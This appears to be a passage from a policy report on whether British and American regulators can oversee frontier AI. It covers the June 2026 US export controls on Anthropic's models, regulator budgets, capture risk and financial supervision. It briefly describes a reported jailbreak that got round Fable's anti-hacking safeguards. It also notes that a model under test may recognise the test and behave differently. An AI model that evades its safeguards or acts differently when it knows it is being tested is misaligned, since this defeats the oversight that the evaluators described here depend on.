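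The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. When an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, the Supreme Court expects Congress to have granted it clearly. In 2021 the Court ended a national ban on evictions that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had imposed to slow the spread of COVID-19. The agency had relied on a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court applied the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old provision of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal.

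Suppose the Commerce Department cited the Defense Production Act to require a licence for training large models. The Act refers to allocating "materials, services, and facilities" but contains nothing about AI or licensing research. Before 2024, the department could have argued that its interpretation was reasonable. Now it would need to show that its interpretation was the best one and that Congress had clearly meant to give it control of a whole industry. It would probably lose, but a rule that only required companies to report test results would have a better chance, since section 705 of the Act explicitly covers collecting information.

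These decisions limit export controls less than they limit most regulation. *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, and Congress exempted most export control decisions from it. Judges also tend to give the executive more freedom on national security, and an agency claims less power when it sends a letter to one company than when it writes a rule for an entire industry. This makes export controls attractive to a government that wants to act quickly.

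### What happened in June 2026

Anthropic had two new models that June. Mythos 5 was very good at finding weaknesses in software, so the company limited who could use it. Fable 5, a public version released on 9 June, had safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the US government beforehand, and a person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

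On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere in the world or releasing one to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

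The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read some software and fix the flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed a few minor weaknesses that other public models could also find.

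David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, described the jailbreak as far more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that it could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had given the warning, as the company later confirmed in a statement that MLex published.

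Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, which was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. It relied on two provisions:

- a regulation about exports for military intelligence use in a small group of countries
- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security

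The first power is an odd basis for the letter, because the regulation concerns particular countries and the letter covered all foreigners. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

The bigger legal problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. So if Anthropic gave a French employee a copy of the weights, that would probably be an export. But a French customer who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

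The department could reply that customers can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct something like a computer program's source code from the finished program, yet under the regulations, sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States is not an export of this kind.

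Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He considers the legal framework at least plausible, because the regulations define technology broadly enough that some of a model's answers might count, perhaps including working instructions for attacking a power grid. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would be strange if existing law already covered it. The government's case looks good for model weights but poor for ordinary customers, who were the main people affected.

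The government withdrew its controls before any court had settled the matter. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Three days later, the government allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June.

Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on procedures for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments.

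While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and sent the government the names of its proposed customers.

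OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, and nobody appears to have cited a statute. But the government had just shut down the best models of OpenAI's main competitor. Sources told Tom's Hardware that Lutnick had also phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without prior approval.

CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 further while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. In early July the company announced a general release for 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the government had told OpenAI it could go ahead. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing had been entirely up to OpenAI.

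### Whether existing powers are enough

In June, the US government got a frontier model off the market in an evening without a new law, which is evidence that existing powers can reach developers. It also got technical staff from both companies to meet officials and obtained promises from Anthropic about future models. No British regulator could have done the same.

Improvising also has the advantage of speed. The Commerce Department has "is informed" letters because making a rule takes months, and a dangerous model could do a lot of harm in that time. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks believed, issuing a crude order on a Friday evening was better than waiting until autumn for a well-drafted one.

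But the letter worked partly by accident. It restricted only foreigners, and American customers lost Fable because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign ones. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept selling to the man with the grudge if he was American, and could have let its American engineers keep using the model internally. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter would have had little left to control.

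The order also depended on the cooperation of Anthropic, which complied although it thought the decision was wrong. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the breadth of the order as unprecedented. A developer with more confidence in its lawyers might have kept its model running and gone to court, where it would have had a good chance of winning on the question of remote access. Nobody knows what the government would have done next. The power is therefore a weak defence against a catastrophe, because it may fail the first time someone challenges it.

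Companies also cannot know what would satisfy the government. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that officials were turning existing legal powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, complained of an informal system with "no consistent rules". Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models when officials singled it out. Officials may have had good technical reasons, but they never published them, so outsiders cannot rule out that they acted on a grudge.

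Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that Congress has set out in law and that is based on technical facts. Some members of Congress also seem to think the government lacks powers it needs. In July a group of them proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

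The administration has meanwhile tried to formalize its arrangements. It finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. That judgment may be unfair, since few people have read the framework, but after what happened in June, a developer would be taking a risk by declining to take part.

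The American powers do reach AI developers, but they are much better suited to stopping a model for a fortnight than to setting conditions that every developer must meet. Their use can also affect other countries without warning. If our bank and hospital had been using Fable, they would have lost it late on a Friday night, British time, because of a letter that no British regulator had seen. British regulators could not have prevented this, and they had no equivalent power to stop a model that the US government accepted.

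## Do regulators have the staff, money and technical knowledge?

Some regulators employ many AI specialists, but probably no sector regulator in Britain or the United States could evaluate a frontier model without outside help. Their resources also differ widely. In February 2026 Ofcom's Andrew Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the regulator had about 100 technology experts and about 60 experts in AI and machine learning. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which gave evidence at the same session, has had the same annual budget of £17.1 million for all its work since 2012.

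### Budgets and staff in Britain

Breeze said the pace of change was Ofcom's biggest challenge, but one that it was "resourced to meet". He may well be right about the products Ofcom regulates. Sixty AI specialists is a substantial team for a public body, but Ofcom estimates that it regulates around 150,000 online services, or 2,500 for each specialist, and it also oversees broadcasting, telecoms and post. Most of those services will never need a specialist's attention. Even so, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee worried in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) that Ofcom had to introduce the new online safety rules and work out its response to AI at the same time.

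The EHRC is in a much worse position. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said that £17.1 million was the minimum it needed to perform its legal duties in 2012, and that freezing its budget since then amounted to a 35% cut in real terms. On that figure, it would need about £26 million today to match its 2012 budget. It expected only a small cost-of-living increase for the next financial year, and it has taken on extra work, such as enforcing gender pay gap reporting rules.

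The EHRC said it would need more money to apply the government's five AI principles on top of its existing work, and that the government had not provided any, according to Local Government Lawyer. Individual cases are also expensive. The EHRC supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the company's facial recognition software failed to identify him. Stephenson said the driver could not have afforded to go to court by himself. A regulator with a frozen budget can fund only a few such cases, and Computer Weekly reports that much of the regulators' enforcement is reactive as a result.

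The ICO's witness, William Malcolm, was less worried about money. He said his office "can always use more to do more" but had to concentrate on where it could have the most effect. In a transcript published by the UK Parliament, a witness at an earlier session described British regulators as "not well resourced or empowered to address AI". The witness gave the example of schools, where the education regulators have no explicit responsibility for how teachers and pupils use technology.

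The government had promised to discuss regulators' future AI needs with them before its 2025 spending review, but Stephenson said nobody did so with the EHRC. In January 2026 the technology department wrote to 19 regulators, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026). The department asked each regulator to publish a plan by May for enabling safe AI innovation, and to report every year on how its approach had helped innovation and growth. Narayan's answer did not mention any money for this extra work.

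### The £10 million fund

The UK government's main attempt to deal with the problem was a one-off £10 million fund, which it announced in February 2024. Ministers said in *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* that the money would "prepare and upskill regulators". It was a small part of a package worth over £100 million, mostly for research and innovation.

The money was slow to reach regulators. When an MP asked how much they had received, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied that it was still working out how to allocate the fund. It expected to launch the fund that summer and spread the money over two financial years.

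The government never planned to split the fund equally, but an equal split gives a fair idea of the scale. Each of the 13 or more regulators with an AI remit would have received at most about £770,000, or £385,000 a year for two years. With the 19 regulators the government wrote to in 2026, each share would have been about £526,000.

A regulator's entire share of the fund, £770,000 (roughly $1 million), would pay for one senior researcher for about five years at the top salary the AI Security Institute has advertised, about £145,000. A single expert could be very useful to a small regulator, but could not test frontier models alone. OpenAI pays much more than the public sector. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the company's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, so the regulator's entire share would not match one average employee's stock for one year.

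The Commons science committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient", particularly when compared with the leading developers' revenues in Britain alone. That comparison is a little unfair, because a regulator doesn't need to be as rich as the companies it oversees, but it does need to hire some of the same people. The committee still broadly supported the sectoral approach. Its chair, Greg Clark, said in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* that it was right to work through existing regulators, but that he was worried about their resources.

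Later grants have gone partly towards helping companies. In September 2025, the government gave £800,000 from its AI Capability Fund to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a partnership between Ofcom, the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The money was for a digital library where innovators could find all the relevant rules in one place (DRCF, 2025). Another £2.7 million was to develop regulators' AI skills so that they could "streamline the regulatory environment" and help products reach the market faster, according to the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*. Both are reasonable things to fund, and some of the skills may also be useful for enforcement, but the library does not help anyone judge whether a model is dangerous.

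### The Turing Institute's study

The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), which the government's Office for AI commissioned, is still the most thorough study of British regulators' readiness. The researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors about whether those regulators could oversee other people's use of AI and whether they could use AI in their own work.

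The researchers found significant gaps in both. Many regulators were at an early stage, and all of them faced similar obstacles:

- limited knowledge and skills
- poor coordination with other regulators
- difficulty in leading and managing organisational change
- lack of money

The interviewees also said that they struggled to attract and keep talented people. Some gaps were within individual regulators and their staff, but others were in the system as a whole, so hiring more people at each regulator would not have fixed everything. For instance, interviewees wanted a shared vocabulary for AI and a map showing which regulators were responsible for which uses. Without these, two well-staffed regulators might both miss a risk that fell between their remits.

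The study relied on what regulators said about themselves, and the institute did not test anyone's ability to assess an AI system. It also predates ChatGPT, so it measured readiness for a much easier problem than today's. Ofcom's hiring shows that some regulators have improved, but the witnesses in 2026 still complained about money and coordination, and the technology had improved much faster than their budgets had grown.

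### The American agencies

American agencies were also struggling in 2022. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University looked for public evidence that federal agencies had carried out the AI tasks set by a 2020 law and two executive orders. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), they could confirm fewer than 40% of the requirements. Agencies with regulatory powers had to publish plans identifying their legal authority over AI, but 88% of those examined had not done so.

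These findings are now old, and they cover only what agencies published, so an agency might have done the work without publishing it. Still, listing an agency's legal powers is much easier than evaluating an AI system. The leaders of four agencies issued their joint statement about existing legal authorities only four months later, when most of the government had not yet published a list of its authorities.

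The Biden administration then began hiring AI specialists across the government, and by late 2024 it said it had recruited more than 250. The Trump administration began cutting staff a few months later, starting with probationary employees, who are mostly recent recruits and are easier to dismiss. These cuts were particularly damaging to AI expertise because many of the agencies' AI experts were recent hires.

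The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety agency that oversees self-driving cars, set up its office for automated vehicles only in 2023. In February 2025 it dismissed about 30 people, many of them from that office, according to the Financial Times. More departures followed, and that spring Reuters reported that NHTSA was losing more than a quarter of its staff.

In the same month, the FDA dismissed some of its medical device reviewers, including people who worked on AI. Within days, it asked many of them to come back. In the spring, the health department cut about 3,500 more FDA jobs. It said the cuts would not affect drug and device reviewers, but reviewers also depend on lawyers, policy staff and administrators.

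The FTC had about 1,315 employees when its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to cut the number to about 1,100. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), delivered that April, describes the FTC as a "small agency", although it covers most of the economy and received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in a single year. The commission was also hiring again, looking for people with the skills to enforce a new law. The law requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a victim's request.

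The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) mainly advises the operators of critical infrastructure and regulates few of them. It had about 3,300 staff at the start of 2025 and 2,540 by that autumn, according to the Department of Homeland Security's plan for a government shutdown. In November, CISA's acting director told staff that about 40% of posts in key areas were vacant and announced plans to recruit in 2026.

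Most of these counts date from 2025, so they are better evidence of the size of the first cuts than of current staffing. They also cover all staff, and only a small minority ever worked on AI. Losing five people from a small technical team may matter more than losing several hundred elsewhere in the agency.

### Why headcount misleads

Even an accurate count of a regulator's AI experts would not show whether the regulator could assess a frontier model, because that work differs from auditing a narrow AI tool.

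Stephenson gave the Joint Committee an example of a narrow tool, the facial recognition software used with the police national database. A Home Office report in November 2025 found that the software produced false matches up to 9.9% of the time for Black women. To measure this, a tester needs a large set of photographs of people whose identities are known. The tester runs each photograph through the software, counts how often it matches the wrong person and compares the results for different groups. Every photograph has a correct answer, and a competent statistician can do the test without knowing much about how the software works.

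Now suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new frontier model could help the man with the grudge to attack his water company. There is no ready-made set of questions with correct answers. The testers would have to do something like this:

1. Build a realistic copy of a water company's control systems, with help from engineers who know how they work.
2. Give the model suitable software tools and let it attempt the attack, perhaps for days.
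3. If it fails, work out whether it lacked the ability or whether the testers set it up badly. A better prompt or another tool might have made the difference.
4. Try to get around the developer's safeguards, as a determined attacker would.
5. Consider whether the model recognised that it was in a test and behaved differently because of that.

They would then have to repeat much of this for the next version. The work requires hackers, infrastructure engineers, machine learning researchers, a lot of computing power and extensive access to the model. A regulator could employ a hundred people who are good at the first kind of testing and nobody who could lead the second. Ofcom's 60 specialists may include some who could, but we can't tell from the number alone.

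An expert in evaluating frontier models, in turn, may not know how a nurse will use an AI summary at the end of a night shift. The health regulator is much more likely to know. It would be wasteful for every regulator to learn to test frontier models. Each needs enough expertise to understand someone else's tests and work out what the results mean for its own industry. That is a more realistic goal, but it depends on someone independent doing the tests.

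### How dependence on companies can lead to capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, and a regulator that depends on companies for information is especially vulnerable.

A frontier developer has nearly all the important information about its model, including how it trained the model, what its own tests found and how customers are using it. Officials who cannot design their own tests have to ask the developer which tests matter and then trust the results. Over time, they will probably adopt the developer's view of what counts as dangerous. Officials also have a reason not to annoy a developer that provides information voluntarily, and some may hope to work there later for several times their current salary.

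In 2024 the Commons science committee was concerned by reports that the AI Security Institute had struggled to get access to models before their release. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's reasons. Naming companies might have embarrassed some into cooperating, but a company that felt mistreated could also have withheld its next model. More than two years later, the institute's access to unreleased models was still insecure, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

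The AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wanted to work with industry to develop good practice that could later inform formal technical standards. This is a sensible position for a body with no legal powers, and standards that ignored the developers' engineers would probably be bad. But it means companies are helping to write rules that may eventually apply to them.

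In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a House of Lords committee warned ministers about regulatory capture. It noted that developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that suited them, and called for stronger governance and transparency in the technology department and the institute. Companies with opposing interests might restrain each other, but they might also agree that regulation should be light.

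None of this shows that developers have captured the institute. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, which suggests its testers do real work. But this is weak evidence of independence, because most developers are glad to have skilled people find their flaws for free. A better test would be a case where the institute wanted a developer to delay a profitable model and the developer disagreed.

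Legal powers to demand information would reduce the dependence but not remove it, because officials would still have to judge what they received.

Ministers can also put pressure on regulators. The 19 regulators now have to report each year on how they have helped AI-driven growth. According to Narayan, the government did not ask them to report how many harms they had prevented. Malcolm told the Joint Committee that protecting the public and supporting growth "do not need to be in tension". That is often true, since people are more likely to use products they trust, but the two aims are more likely to conflict when a regulator is deciding whether to stop a popular product.

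### Sharing experts

The Turing Institute proposed a shared hub to address the skills shortage. Its staff would study how companies were using AI, look for gaps between regulators' remits, train officials, build software tools that any regulator could use and help regulators to share specialists. The idea makes most sense for small regulators, because a hub serving a dozen regulators can offer a career to an AI expert whom one of them might need for only six weeks a year. The researchers wanted the hub to be politically independent and participation to be voluntary.

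Britain has built only parts of such a hub. Since 2020, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has brought together staff from its members to study algorithms, but it has only four members, and the EHRC is not among them. The EHRC did work with the forum on a one-off project about fairness in AI. The Turing researchers had already found that such forums covered only some regulators and lacked reliable funding. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body yet coordinated AI regulation. So there is little evidence about whether a properly funded hub would work.

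Technical institutes have a better record. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the AI Security Institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. This is the best evidence that a government can compete for AI experts, some of whom will presumably accept less money for the chance to do public service and get early access to new models. Non-profit organisations around the world have adopted the institute's testing tools, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

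It is less clear how much this success helps the sector regulators, because nobody seems to have measured whether the institute's findings change what regulators do. The arrangement is also fragile. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that the government must protect the institute's access to talent.

### Contractors and AI tools

Regulators can also use outside experts. The ICO has a new power to require technical reports at a company's expense, and a similar power could let even a regulator with a small budget commission an expensive examination. Malcolm said the reports would let the ICO "look under the hood" at how companies build and test their models. But many of the people qualified to write them also work with the developers, or would like to. The ICO also still needs its own staff to ask the right questions and notice a weak answer. The power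 was only just coming into force when Malcolm gave evidence, so it had no track record.

The newest idea is for regulators to use AI themselves. The FCA regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more for money laundering, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). It could not plausibly hire enough people to read everything these firms submit, so it plans to use generative AI to sort the information and speed up authorisations. In June 2026 its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said it was also exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to market abuse, working through a billion rows of data a day.

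An agent of this kind might detect that someone bought a company's shares shortly before a takeover, collect that person's other trades and pass the file to an investigator. This seems a good use of AI, because the volume of data is the main problem and a human can check each suspicious case. The agent will still miss some cases, since nobody checks the ones it does not flag. So far the FCA has only described plans, and it would need to publish how many real cases its agents find and miss before anyone could say that they work.

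In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa to help summarise documents and review applications. The next month, CNN reported that some employees had found it making up studies. The FDA said that using it was voluntary. Today's models are much better, but a reviewer still has to know the subject well enough to catch a convincing mistake. Tools like this therefore work best for regulators that already have experts.

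AI agents may be less helpful for overseeing frontier models. An agent could save a small team a great deal of time by running thousands of tests on a new model overnight. But the best agents run on frontier models, so the regulator would be relying on one developer's product to check another's, or even the developer's own. It could also lose access to its testing tool without warning, as Fable's customers did in June 2026.

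## How well are financial regulators coping with advanced AI?

Financial regulators have moved quickly to prepare banks for advanced AI, but they still see very little of the companies that build it. Finance is the most favourable test of the sectoral approach. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, has about 5,500 staff, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) from its leaders, and is funded by fees on the firms it regulates. The Bank of England checks the financial soundness of banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). PRA supervisors deal with the largest firms all year round instead of waiting for complaints. If these bodies struggle with a general-purpose model, smaller regulators will probably do worse.

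### The Treasury Committee's warning

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, published a report on AI in financial services. It found that about 75% of British financial firms were using AI. The figure comes from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA and counts everything from fraud filters to chatbots, so it is little guide to how much firms depend on frontier models.

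Witnesses had told the committee about harm to customers, such as credit and insurance decisions that nobody could explain and misleading financial advice from chatbots. They also described risks to the whole system. Many firms rely on a few American technology companies, and AI trading systems that all react to bad news in the same way could deepen a market crash. The MPs concluded that the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA were taking a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. They made three main recommendations:

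- The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests specific to AI.
- The FCA should publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much senior managers need to know about the systems they answer for.
- The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would let financial regulators oversee them directly.

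In a stress test, regulators imagine a severe event and work out whether banks would survive it. In an AI version, they might imagine that trading systems at several banks, all running on the same model, try to sell government bonds on the same morning.

### The three replies

The committee published the replies on 16 April. All three bodies rejected the "wait and see" label (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*).

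The Treasury replied that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of their technology, including AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). It wanted AI to be adopted safely rather than at any cost, and it would keep the framework under review. It was gathering evidence on critical third parties and expected to make its first decisions during 2026, but it did not promise that these would include AI companies. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was perplexed by this "apparent inertia", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

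Deputy governor Breeden (2026) replied for the Bank in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She pointed to the model risk principles the Bank had issued in 2023 and to the PRA's decision to make AI a priority for its supervisors in 2026. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, had found that firms were not yet using generative AI or AI agents in ways that endangered that system, though the risk could grow rapidly. Breeden agreed that stress tests were useful but did not commit to one devoted to AI. The Bank would add AI scenarios to its existing tests and run simulations to see when trading agents might herd.

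The FCA replied that its rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection already covered AI. It relies mainly on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for ordinary customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a business. It had explained in 2024 how both apply to AI. It also lets firms try out AI in a "Supercharged Sandbox" with computing power and realistic data. It had commissioned a review of the longer term from Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors.

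The committee's label was unfair to the Bank, which had been studying AI for years. But most of the work Breeden listed was research, meetings and guidance, which prepare regulators to act but don't yet change much. The criticism fits the Treasury better, because it had held a specific legal power over important suppliers since 2023 and had not used it.

### How a supervisor sees an AI model

If the bank in the earlier example starts using its frontier model to help decide who gets a loan, a British supervisor can examine the model at three points.

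1. **The bank's risk controls.** The bank should keep a list of its models, rank them by how much damage a mistake could do, have people who did not build them check that they work, and monitor them afterwards. For the loan model, it might run thousands of old applications through the system and compare the answers with who actually repaid. The supervisor can ask for the results and question the executive in charge.

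2. **The outsourcing rules.** The bank remains responsible for a service it buys. It has to identify the suppliers that its important services depend on, manage the risks and plan for losing them. Its most important contracts should also give it and its regulators rights to information and audits. The supervisor can read the contract and the plan.

3. **The critical third parties regime.** If the Treasury designates a supplier, the Bank, the PRA and the FCA can make demands of it directly. These include tests of how it would cope with a disaster, reports of incidents, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026). Banks keep all their own duties under the outsourcing rules.

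A bank that uses another company's AI model can test the model's answers but usually can't inspect how the developer trained it. The bank's audit rights cover the service it buys, and a developer with thousands of customers has little reason to open its training records to one of them. So the bank's supervisor has no routine way of learning what the developer's safety tests found, or whether an update changed how the model assesses self-employed borrowers.

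Designating the cloud company that runs the model would only partly help. A cloud company can explain why a data centre failed, but it may not know any better than the bank why the model has started turning down good borrowers.

Designating the developer itself would help more, but the regime has a narrow purpose. Breeden described it as managing the risks from a failure or disruption in the services that a supplier provides to financial firms. It is well suited to an outage, but not to a model that works reliably for every bank while also helping criminals attack them.

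### When many banks use the same model

Supervisors who check each bank separately also miss the danger of many banks relying on the same model. They can each mistake a shared fault for a local problem, as can regulators in different industries. If an update made one model worse at spotting fraud at ten banks, supervisors might not notice the common cause until someone compared the banks' losses.

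A faulty update could also block salary payments at all ten banks on the same day. Each bank might have a sensible plan for switching to another model, but if they all plan to switch to the same one, its supplier may not be able to serve them all at once.

Mills similarly concluded that supervision cannot stay firm-by-firm, because shared dependence on AI creates risks across the whole system (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, 2026). In a report published the same month, two industry executives appointed by the government as AI champions for finance also worried about British firms' dependence on a few global model and cloud providers, some of them outside direct regulatory oversight (Stevens & Bolton, *AI Adoption Plan*, 2026).

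### The first critical third parties

The Treasury finally used its power in July 2026, when it designated European or British subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. Regulators began overseeing them on 13 July, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Treasury did not designate OpenAI or Anthropic, and it chose none of the four for developing frontier models. Banks often use AI models through these cloud services, so regulators may learn something about the models indirectly.

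Getting even this far took years. The Bank had been watching cloud providers since 2018 and concluded in 2021 that relying on so few of them could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament created the regime in 2023, and the regulators published their detailed rules in November 2024. Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system* notes that the European Union has already designated 19 suppliers under its equivalent law.

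The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee that the delay had "created operational risk". He said the regulators had recommended moving sooner, "but who owns that risk?" He suggested a statutory deadline, perhaps 30 days, for the Treasury to respond to a regulator's recommendation. The regulators had spotted this problem early and had the staff to deal with it, but ministers had to make the decision.

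The Treasury Committee welcomed the designations and said the government might need to designate specific AI firms as finance relies on them more, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). The government has also accepted all the recommendations of its AI champions, who wanted faster progress on the regime, including an assessment of the main AI and cloud providers. The champions also proposed that firms share reports of AI incidents and near misses. These reports could reveal patterns that ten separate supervisors would miss, but the scheme would be voluntary, and a bank may not want its rivals to know about its near misses.

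### The Mills Review

The FCA's main step since April has been to publish *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) on 6 July. Mills, who was about to leave the FCA, examined how AI could change retail finance by 2030. He drew on 140 written submissions, according to PwC's *FCA-commissioned review sets seven-point AI agenda for retail finance* (2026), and made seven recommendations to the FCA's board. He wanted the FCA to adapt the boundary of what it regulates, strengthen oversight of the whole system, create a framework for AI agents that act for customers, and use AI in its own supervision.

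Mills thought the FCA's broad principles were still a sound basis for overseeing AI, though CMS's *The Mills Review* (2026) notes that he expected them to come under strain as AI acts more independently. As an FCA executive, he was likely to approve of its principles. His view that the FCA has to change how it supervises is more telling, because it was less comfortable for his employer.

The limits of the FCA's remit are already causing problems. If a regulated adviser tells a woman to move her pension into a bad investment, the FCA can investigate and she may get compensation. She probably has neither protection if the same advice comes from a general-purpose chatbot. Sarah Pritchard, the FCA's deputy chief executive, told MPs that AI models "as they are currently constructed, are outside our regulatory perimeter". The FCA had warned consumers about this gap, which is useful but doesn't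 improve the chatbot's advice.

According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the FCA planned to review the boundary within three to six months and publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. It would not change the Consumer Duty or the Senior Managers Regime. The examples would partly meet the Treasury Committee's request for guidance.

The FCA's leaders gave evidence nine days after the review. Its chair, Ashley Alder, said that new risks were emerging faster than regulators "across the piece" could respond, and that harm increasingly began outside regulated firms. Hillier said "We are outgunned" after Rathi mentioned rumours that top people at AI companies earn as much as $300 million.

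### American rules on AI models

Most of the American financial regulators interviewed for a May 2025 review of AI oversight also considered their existing authority sufficient to supervise financial institutions' use of AI, reports the law firm Orrick (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, conducted the review.

The GAO found a clear exception in the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, or member-owned savings and loan cooperatives. The NCUA has no authority to examine the technology companies that serve credit unions, even though credit unions increasingly depend on these companies for AI. The GAO recommended in 2015 that Congress consider granting this authority, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. As a result, the NCUA cannot inspect a credit union's supplier even when other federal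 examiners may be able to inspect the same company because a bank uses it.

The GAO also criticised the NCUA's guidance on model risk as "limited in scope and detail", according to America's Credit Unions' *GAO report finds NCUA lacks tools to aid AI oversight*. The NCUA's web page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* now offers resources for vetting AI suppliers, but small credit unions have to do the vetting themselves because the NCUA has no power to do it.

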